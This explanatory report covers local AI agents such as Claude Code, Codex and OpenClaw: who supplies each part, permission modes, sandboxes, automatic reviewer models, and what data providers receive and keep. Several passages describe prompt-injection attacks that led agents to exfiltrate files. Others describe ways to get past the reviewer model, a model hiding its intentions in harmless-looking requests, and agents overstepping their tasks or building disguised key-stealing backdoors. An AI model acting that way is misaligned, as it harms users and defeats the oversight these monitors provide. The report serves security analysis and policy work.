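# Provider Visibility and Responsibility When AI Agents Run on Users' Own Machines

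## How local agents are built and who supplies each part

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. In a local agent, that software runs on the user's computer, where it can read files, run commands and send requests over the network. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are local agents that programmers use to write and repair code. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The model behind each of them usually runs on a company's servers.

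Other agents run entirely on the company's infrastructure. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that when Claude runs code in the chat service claude.ai, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's infrastructure and nothing executes on the user's machine. Claude Code instead works on the user's files through the user's command line and network connection, and Anthropic depends on what the program sends back.

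### One cycle, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a folder or delete a file by itself, so a second program does this. Willison's *How coding agents work* calls this agent program a "harness" for the model, and Anthropic uses the same word.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the messages that Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on the user's machine, exchanges with the model. If the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, for example, the agent program first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions for the model, a list of the available tools, a note on what the current settings permit, the name of the folder the user is working in, and the request itself. The program sends this over the internet to the model's server, which adds its own system message, runs the model and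 streams the output back.

The model's output is either a final answer or a tool call. Here it is a tool call, a few lines of structured text that name the shell tool and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The agent program reads the tool call, applies the permission mode (the setting that decides which actions need the user's consent) and only then runs the command. It adds the README's text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the server. The next output may be another tool call, such as an edit to the file, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

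Codex resends the full conversation with each call to the model. Bolin says one reason is that OpenAI's servers then do not have to store it between calls, which suits customers who have opted out of data retention. When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

This matters to anyone who later tries to establish what an agent did, because the server receives a command's output, which may not show everything the command did. If a command starts a script that rewrites two hundred files and prints "done", the server receives "done", and the model provider learns of the changes only if a later step reads those files. The user's machine holds a fuller record. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home folder, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. But each result in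 that file is also only what the tool returned, so it may not list the two hundred files either.

### Who controls which part

The model, the agent program, the tools, the settings and the machine rarely all come from one supplier.

A model provider is a company that develops a model and offers it as a service or a download. If the provider also hosts the model, it can update the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or withdraw it. The provider has less control over the instructions the model receives. In Codex, the server controls the system message, but the standing instructions and the list of tools come from the program on the user's machine. The user can replace those instructions by editing a configuration file. The program, Codex CLI, is open source, so anyone can read and change it.

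The tools come from the widest mix of suppliers. Codex brings its own shell tool, OpenAI's servers offer a web search, and users add other tools themselves, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Codex puts only its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic warns that when a tool runs on someone else's server, the operator can change what it does after the user has approved it, whereas a user can inspect an installed tool and keep it at one version. So a company or hobbyist that has never dealt with the user or the model provider may alter an agent's behaviour without changing anything on the user's machine.

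The user controls the settings, or often the employer does on a work computer. Claude Code accepts organisation-wide policies as well as personal preferences. The machine limits what the agent can do. Claude Code can in principle run any command the user could type. OpenClaw starts in a workspace folder but can reach files elsewhere on the disk unless the user turns on sandboxing.

### Three arrangements

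Most local agents fit one of three arrangements.

In arrangement A, one company supplies both the agent program and the model. The standard cases are Claude Code with Claude and Codex with GPT, and another is Claude Cowork, which Anthropic made for general office work. The company knows its own program and receives the model traffic, meaning the prompts, tool results and outputs that pass between the program and the model's servers. But Anthropic also lets customers run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for models, in which case the requests go first to Amazon, a third party.

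In arrangement B, someone other than the model provider supplies the agent program. OpenClaw is the prominent example. Peter Steinberger started it in Austria as a weekend project, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. A US non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. A second major version followed, which InfoQ covered in *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

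OpenClaw's core is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server. It receives chat messages, calls a model and runs tools. Users can extend it with skills (reusable written instructions) and plugins from a public registry named ClawHub, many of them written by strangers. Users also choose the model, and OpenClaw's *Works with everything* lists the options: a paid key from a model provider, an existing subscription, an enterprise cloud, or the user's own hardware. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026), advised clients to ban OpenClaw from work devices unless they had specifically approved and secured it, and regulators have also issued warnings.

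The foundation's slogan is "Your agent, your machine, your rules". By its own count, 4.5 million new "claws" appear every week. The foundation is not fully independent. OpenClaw names OpenAI as a major donor, and Steinberger leads a team at OpenAI while still making the project's technical decisions. Microsoft has built a commercial product, Scout, on OpenClaw's code.

An OpenClaw user who wants Claude can buy access directly from Anthropic or through a reseller such as Amazon. If they use a reseller, what Anthropic receives depends on the terms for the model. For Claude Fable 5, according to OpenClaw's *Amazon Bedrock* guide, Amazon requires customers to agree that Anthropic will receive their prompts and outputs and may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Only a few companies supply the models behind most agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented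 30 prominent agents, local and otherwise, as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

In arrangement C, the model also runs on the user's machine. This requires an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that open-source models also include the training data and code. OpenClaw can download an open-weight model during setup and start it. Prompts then don't have to leave the computer, and the model's developer may not know that the user exists. The user also goes without any checks that a hosted service applies. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that local models lack hosted providers' safety filters. However, according to OpenClaw, instructions sent through WhatsApp still pass through the chat service's servers.

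| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Claude Code with Claude | OpenClaw with Claude | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
| Source of the agent program | The model provider | An open-source project or another company | Any of these |
| Where the model runs | Servers of the model provider or a reseller | Servers of the model provider or a reseller | The user's own hardware |
| Who can update or withdraw the model | The model provider | The model provider | The user |

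These descriptions apply to a setup, and the same product can fit different ones depending on how it is configured. Codex works with any server that uses the same interface as OpenAI's, including the one in LM Studio, a program for running models at home. OpenClaw users can choose a local model first and a hosted one as the fallback, and the program switches between them on any turn when a model fails to respond. An investigator who knows only that OpenClaw was running on a computer therefore cannot tell whether any company received the prompts.

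### How good the downloadable models are

Arrangement C is a serious option because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November), and it excludes models that laboratories have not released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses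 other data and estimates a lag of roughly four months. Mozilla promotes open software, but its estimate is, if anything, less favorable to open models than Raschka's.

Hardly anyone can run these models at home, though. Ergo has on the order of a trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends models with 9 to 12 billion parameters for a graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and a 35-billion-parameter model for the company's small desktop AI computer. OpenClaw cautions that a model that answers a short question properly may still fail at an agent's longer tasks. For now, arrangement C with a near-frontier model is for organisations with their own servers, and private users who want to keep everything on a laptop have to accept a much smaller model.

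### Provider, deployer and user

The EU's AI Act, which assigns many of the legal duties at issue, has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them, because a typical agent contains such a model and counts as a system by having an interface. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

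The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The user, in the ordinary sense, is whoever instructs the agent, and may or may not be the deployer. These terms can be confusing because software manuals call any company that serves a model a "provider".

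Roles are fairly easy to assign in arrangement A. Anthropic is the provider of both Claude and Claude Code, a firm that has its programmers use Claude Code is the deployer, and the programmers are users. In arrangement B, Anthropic is still the provider of the model, but the provider of the whole system is harder to name. The foundation publishes the agent program, but the person who installs it picks the model, tools and permissions, and the agent can't work without those choices. Arrangement C has the same difficulty, and the model's developer may be a company on another continent whose only link to the user is a download.

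A freelance accountant might install OpenClaw, connect it to Claude and to a mailbox full of client correspondence, write a skill for chasing unpaid invoices, and leave it running overnight. The accountant is the user and, because the work is professional, also the deployer. If the accountant used the same setup only to plan family holidays, there would be no deployer in the Act's sense. The accountant has also built part of the system, and selling the setup to other accountants under a brand name would look very much like acting as a provider. Even an accountant who kept it private might be a provider, because under the Act a person can put a system into service for their own use. Individuals can also build an agent without a laboratory, since Anthropic sells access to its models and offers a kit, described in its *How the agent loop works*, for embedding Claude Code's cycle in one's own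 application.

Suppose that one morning the accountant's client files are gone. Who can find out what happened, and who is responsible? Anthropic sorts the risks by whether they start with a user who gave a careless or malicious instruction, a model that took a harmful step nobody had asked for, or an outsider who planted instructions in something the agent read. The empty folder may look the same in all three cases. Some of the evidence is on the accountant's disk, some on Anthropic's servers, and some may be with the operator of a tool that the accountant added months ago and forgot.

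## The settings users choose and what they change

A local agent's settings heavily affect how much damage it can do. Claude Code and Codex both combine a permission mode with a sandbox. These settings are easy to confuse because turning on the sandbox and turning off permission checks both reduce how often the user sees a prompt. Only the sandbox limits what a bad command can do.

### Permission modes and sandboxes

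According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Plan mode lets Claude research and propose changes without making them. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code doesn't ask before making changes inside the working folder. Despite the mode's name, this includes common commands that move or delete files. In auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions.

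Auto mode is now the default for new sessions on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic first offered it as an optional research preview, as described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and began making it the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands by default can change files only in the current workspace and have no network access. Codex asks for the user's approval before going beyond those limits. It recommends read-only access for folders without version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. Most folders of client correspondence would not have it.

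The default sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) lists commands run in it as able to read files anywhere on the disk. The network block also applies only to those commands, so the agent program still sends their output to the model's server.

Codex used to have an "untrusted" setting that required the user's approval for every change, even one the sandbox already allowed. Vaughan reports that OpenAI removed it on 20 August 2026, six days after Anthropic changed its default. Users who want as many approval prompts now have to write rules for particular commands. Around the same time, OpenAI corrected the sandbox on Linux and Windows to block some locations that it could not evaluate but had previously left accessible.

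| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Auto mode, in which a second model reviews riskier actions | Changes only in the workspace, no network for commands, user approves exceptions |
| Least restricted mode | `bypassPermissions`: tool calls run without prompts or safety checks | `--yolo`: no sandbox and no approvals |

Anthropic tells users to use `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments. When users first start it, Anthropic shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks, which could matter in a dispute over fault. Rules that block specific actions still apply, and a prompt still appears before a command that would delete, for example, the whole home folder. Users can remove that prompt too, with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. OpenAI's desktop app has an equivalent, full access, which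 appears in the menu only after users enable it in the app's settings, according to OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "Permissions").

### Connected tools and standing instructions

Codex always asks before a connected tool takes an action that the tool's own description marks as destructive. This check depends on the tool's author labelling the action honestly. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* also lists controls that let users switch off individual tools or block everything labelled destructive.

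Lists of permitted network addresses have a similar weakness. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that files could leave Claude Cowork through an address the product had to allow in order to work, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic fixed the flaw and concluded that allowing an address means allowing every function available there.

Users write standing instructions in text files, such as `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. These influence what the model tends to do but don't restrict what the program can do. If the accountant writes "never delete client files", the model will probably comply, but nothing on the machine enforces it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model also receives these instructions and the user's messages, and it treats a limit such as "don't push" (don't upload the code) as a reason to block the action. But a limit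 the user stated during a long conversation can disappear when the conversation is condensed. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which the program enforces, for anything that must never happen.

A project folder can also contain settings written by a stranger. Codex loads these only after the user marks the project as trusted, and Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn on auto mode or `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic has fixed several flaws that took effect before the user agreed to trust a folder.

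### Automatic review of approvals

Claude Code's auto mode first applies any rules the user has written. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a reviewing model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. This model blocks, among other things, sending sensitive data to outside addresses and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so malicious text on a web page can't reach it directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to prompting the user for approval.

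Codex's version is optional and narrower, considering only requests that already need approval, mainly those to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stopped for a human in the other three.

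The reviewer also rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task. But Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could mislead it into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

### How people use the settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on approvals. New Claude Code users ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

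Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures measure only how often people intervened, and an interruption need not prevent any harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, and people who disliked working this way may have left long before their 750th session. The data also predate auto mode, so sessions with full auto-approval had no second model checking them.

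Users seem to pay little attention to individual prompts. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved roughly 93% of them, and by August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented and only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they examine plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

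A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may do better on their own machines, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, but the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

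Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit among OpenAI's staff, including one configuration file that permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

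Programmers who review an agent's code carefully may still overlook the actions that produced it. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

Anthropic also reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but this figure doesn't directly measure how much harm the sandbox prevents. In another test, the company found that auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions, meaning steps that go beyond what the user wanted, while blocking about 0.4% of harmless commands. These rates measure how well the reviewer recognises such actions, not how often they occur or how well it handles deliberate attacks. The 89% from the later experiment doesn't show that the reviewer improved,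 because the test was different.

Anthropic has also compared real sessions. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sample covers only accounts that let Anthropic use their data, a model graded the sessions, and people may choose different modes for different work. Even so, this comparison is the closest thing available to a measure of actual harm.

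Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic cites tests by the firm Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded in `bypassPermissions`, so the models, rather than the reviewer, provided most of the protection in those tests. Apollo Research designed separate attacks to find the reviewer's weak points, and these still got past it 7% of the time after Anthropic had strengthened it.

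### Three isolation designs

Anthropic uses a different form of isolation for each of its three main agent products.

| Design | Product | What the agent can reach | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | claude.ai | No files on the user's machine | Nothing |
| Sandbox on the user's system | Claude Code | Can read files; can write in the workspace; no network by default | Judge shell commands when a prompt appears |
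| Local virtual machine | Claude Cowork | The folder the user selects, plus any connected services | Choose the folder and the services |

The server container protects the user's files best but is the least useful for working on them. Claude Code's sandbox starts quickly and lets the agent work in the user's own environment, but a process outside the sandbox controls whether it is enforced for each command. A tired user can approve a command that then runs without the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

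Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to read shell commands, so the product uses a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the user's computer. Code running there can't access the rest of the disk. The virtual machine makes the product slower to start and gives employers less insight into what happens inside it. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent in the virtual machine, then moved the part that communicates with the model outside it, because any startup failure had made the product unusable. Connected tools installed on the computer also run outside it.

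The user still decides which folder to share with the virtual machine, so Anthropic's own comparison is somewhat generous in describing it as not relying on the user at all. But most people can understand this decision, and they make it once. Cowork also offers a setting that permits reading and writing but not deletion. If the accountant had shared the client folder that way, the agent could still have made bad edits, but it shouldn't have been able to empty the folder.

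### Who can fix a setting

On a private computer, the user makes the final choice of settings. Claude Code users can change mode during a session with a keyboard shortcut, but `bypassPermissions` is available only if they enabled it at the start.

Employers can take some of these choices away. In Claude Code's managed settings, an administrator can set the starting mode, turn off auto mode or block `bypassPermissions`. For Codex, *Permission Profiles End-to-End* (Vaughan, 2026) distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. A company might require approval for anything outside the sandbox, rule out full access and forbid the command that deletes files. These limits apply to the official program, but Codex is open source and staff could install a modified version without them. An employer who wants to enforce the limits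 therefore also has to control what staff can install.

The company that makes the agent program influences users' settings mainly through defaults. In August, Anthropic moved users who had never chosen a mode into auto mode, but left existing choices in place unless the user agreed to switch. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers, and sessions then start in Manual mode. The legal weight of a default depends partly on EU rules about security.

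All these settings are part of the agent program, not the model, so Claude Code's modes and managed settings don't apply when someone uses Claude through OpenClaw. Anthropic can still train the model to be careful and can filter what passes through its servers, but it can't set a boundary on that user's machine.

### Hard limits or user choice

The case for hard limits is that they work regardless of why something went wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and Claude carried out the data theft they called for in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the user's request has little basis for blocking it when the request itself is the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the theft. It recommends setting these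 limits first and treating the model's behaviour as a further layer of protection.

However, people tend to remove limits that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues argue that blocking routine network requests pushes users towards full access, which has no limits. Anthropic opposes rules requiring human approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since an agent that works for hours without stopping is worth more to customers. But the experiment with paid testers supports their position, and a law requiring a prompt for each command would mostly make users click through more prompts.

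That argument applies only to approvals, though. Limits on what an agent can reach, such as a folder boundary, work just as well when the user is tired. They do have to fit the work, because a programmer who needs the network every few minutes will switch off a sandbox that forbids it, whereas someone who only wants invoices sorted may never notice the restriction. Anthropic's principle of matching isolation to what the user can judge seems right, and it supports strict default limits for non-programmers, with deliberate, narrow exceptions. Employers can impose these limits on staff, but people working on their own computers will usually have them only if the agent program's supplier turns them on from the start.

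## What reaches the provider: model traffic and telemetry

A model provider can receive model traffic and telemetry from a local agent. A hosted model can't work without the model traffic. Telemetry is data the agent program sends about its own operation, such as how long a command took or whether the program crashed. A user can turn off most telemetry and keep working. Neither kind of data gives the provider an independent view of the user's disk.

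### A script that prints "done"

Suppose a user opens Claude Code in a folder of photos, with approvals switched off and no sandbox, and types "tidy this folder and delete the duplicates". Claude asks for a list of the files, and Claude Code sends back several thousand names. Claude then writes a script, `tidy.py`, that goes through every subfolder and deletes any file with the same name as an earlier one. Claude Code saves the script, then runs it at Claude's next request. The script prints "done", Claude Code returns that word to the server, and Claude tells the user the folder is tidy.

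The folder contains "Old scans", a shortcut the user made years ago to a folder of scanned receipts elsewhere on the disk. The scanner numbered its files the same way as the camera, so the script deletes 340 receipts.

Anthropic's servers handled four requests in this session. Together, these contained the user's instruction, the file names, the full text of the script (the model wrote it on those servers), the command that ran it, and "done". A reader could tell that a script able to delete files had apparently finished running, but not that "Old scans" led out of the folder, because a simple listing shows a shortcut by its name, like any other item. A careful reader might notice that the script follows shortcuts, but couldn't tell whether that mattered without knowing what was on the disk.

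| | A: Claude Code with Claude | B: OpenClaw with Claude | C: OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, file names, script, "done" | Anthropic receives them | Anthropic receives them | The model's developer receives nothing |
| Whether approvals were off | Anthropic can tell from usage data | Anthropic can tell only if the prompt mentions it | The developer never learns this |
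| Which requests belong to one session | Anthropic can link them | Anthropic has no reliable way to link them | The developer has no requests to link |
| Claude Code's telemetry | Anthropic receives it unless the user opts out | None, because Claude Code isn't running | None |
| Which files the script deleted | Anthropic never learns this | Anthropic never learns this | The developer never learns this |

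The table describes a user who buys access directly from Anthropic. If the requests go through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon receives them first, and Anthropic may receive none of them. The last row applies only if the user sends no further messages. If the user later types "where are my receipts?", the server receives that question along with the results of any search Claude then runs.

How much data the provider receives depends partly on how the model writes its scripts. If `tidy.py` had printed the path of each file it deleted, Claude Code would have sent all 340 paths to Anthropic with the next request, and Claude might have detected the mistake and warned the user. Training models to write scripts that list their deletions would be an easy improvement, although it would also send more of users' file names to the provider.

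The evidence available to a provider also depends on where a script runs. Anthropic offers a separate code execution tool that uses containers on its own servers, and it may keep data from those containers for up to 30 days, according to its *API and data retention*. A script that went wrong there would leave evidence Anthropic could access, but it couldn't have touched the receipts.

### Joining requests and telling real actions from tests

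Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it makes the program. It cannot reliably do this when other programs, including OpenClaw, call Claude through its public API.

An agent program often resends the whole conversation with each call, so a late request contains most of what came before. But a single task can involve several conversations, because the program may start subagents that each have their own. It may also replace a long history with a summary. OpenClaw can switch to another company's model partway through, so that neither company receives everything. A provider that gets two requests about the same photo folder has to guess whether they come from one agent, two agents, or a user who gave up and started again.

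For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic individually analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call on scales from 1 to 10, using the system prompt and conversation history that came with it. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

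All three figures reflect how actions appeared to Claude from text alone, and a command such as `python3 tidy.py` can look reversible even if the script's effects are not. The true share of irreversible actions on users' machines could therefore be higher than 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. The 80% estimate for safeguards is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight. Claude's judgements can also miss oversight, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a step that Anthropic doesn't see.

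The averages also combine tasks with different levels of human involvement. Some form of it appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so a long coding job with hundreds of edits counts for far more than a short task that sends one disastrous email. To protect customers' privacy, it also left out groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, and an unusual and dangerous use could be in one of those groups.

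Simulated actions also look like real ones. In one group of calls, agents traded cryptocurrency for profit with an average autonomy score of 7.7, and Anthropic could not determine whether anyone executed the trades. The tool might have been connected to a live account or to a test with play money, and the model would have received "order filled" in either case. One of the riskiest groups consisted of attempts to build backdoors, disguised as ordinary features, that would steal API keys (the passwords programs use to call a service). Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests of how an agent would behave. A provider will obstruct security testers if it blocks all such calls and let some thefts through if it assumes they are tests.

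Anthropic can't always recognise requests from its own products. In one attack on Claude Cowork, someone hid instructions and an API key in a file. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files, through a permitted address, to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy, a program that inspects traffic, and having it accept only requests that carry the session's own token. It had to put the proxy inside the virtual machine on the user's computer because, to the server, a Cowork request was "indistinguishable from any other API client".

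This seems to conflict with the claim that Anthropic can link Claude Code sessions, but the linking probably relies on labels supplied by the program. These labels are good enough for statistics about ordinary use, but they can't prove which program sent a request, since someone with a valid key can send requests without them. Anthropic adds that once malicious text has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, so it prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, despite the added delay.

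### How long providers keep the traffic

The owner of the receipts may not miss them until a tax return is due. By then the model traffic may be gone.

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps Claude Code data from personal plans for 30 days, or for five years if the user allows Anthropic to use it to improve its models. Whether a copy of `tidy.py` still exists after three months could therefore depend on a privacy setting that the user chose for other reasons. The same source gives a standard period of 30 days for business customers. Anthropic's newer API documentation, from December 2026, differs slightly, describing prompts and outputs as not retained by default, except with the company's most capable models. A business that needs certainty can check its contract.

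Anthropic keeps some business records much longer. Organisations can use its Compliance API to retrieve records of their use of Claude, including transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' machines. Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set its own finite period. A transcript of the photo session would still contain only "done" as the script's result.

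OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. For Codex, the period depends on how the user signs in. The API customer's settings apply when the user signs in with an API key, whereas Codex on a personal ChatGPT Plus or Pro plan follows OpenAI's consumer terms, according to *The 42-State Attorneys General Investigation into OpenAI* (Vaughan, 2026). Companies whose staff sign in through ChatGPT can export full prompts and responses for up to 30 days. That export omits sessions that use an API key, according to *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026).

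Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider processes their prompts and outputs but doesn't store them after returning the response. The provider still receives the same data, and automatic checks can still examine each request as it passes, but the provider can't go back and review it later. For Claude Code, Anthropic offers zero data retention to qualified Enterprise accounts and to commercial customers who use API keys, but not to users on personal plans.

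The arrangement also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its systems flag the session as a violation of its usage policy. It may also keep usage statistics if the customer has left Claude Code's metrics on. Zero retention covers only requests made under the organisation's account, so it doesn't apply when an employee signs in with a personal account. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever arrangement the customer has.

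### Retention for the most capable models

Zero retention makes it harder to detect misuse spread over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) covers a briefing in which Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question alone could come from a conscientious administrator. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

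In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with what it calls Covered Models, which now include Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, be kept for at least 30 days. By default, no employee can read these conversations, though a small group of approved reviewers can examine content that automated systems have flagged. Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

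OpenAI did not follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), it acknowledged that its existing checks for zero-retention customers covered each interaction separately. It proposed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text. OpenAI now lists this as an option for API customers who set up their own storage. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

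Anthropic has since introduced a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer therefore needs staff to handle the alerts. While this option rolls out, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also allows some eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time.

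These systems are mainly designed to find people who misuse a model. OpenAI also mentions agents that carry on after being told to stop. But when a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and gets a plausible script, the user has done nothing suspicious, and the agent appears to have done nothing suspicious either. The session with the receipts would probably pass every check. Longer retention would help only if the user reported the loss while the provider still had the traffic.

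### Access through a cloud reseller

Many businesses reach Claude through a cloud company, and the rules for their data have changed within the past six months. With earlier models on Bedrock, prompts and outputs stayed inside Amazon's systems. Using Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock at first required customers to share them with Anthropic, and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that this included human review. The data must still be retained for 30 days, but Anthropic now states that it stays within the cloud provider's environment on both Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform.

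Anthropic sometimes receives the traffic even when a customer buys Claude from a cloud company. Amazon's customers can choose between Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data, and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic does. Google Cloud also has one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. An investigator who finds only an Amazon invoice would need to know which product it was for to tell which company processed the data.

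| Route to Claude | Who processes prompts and outputs | Claude Code's metrics and error reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | On by default |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Off by default |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Off by default |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Off by default |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Off by default |

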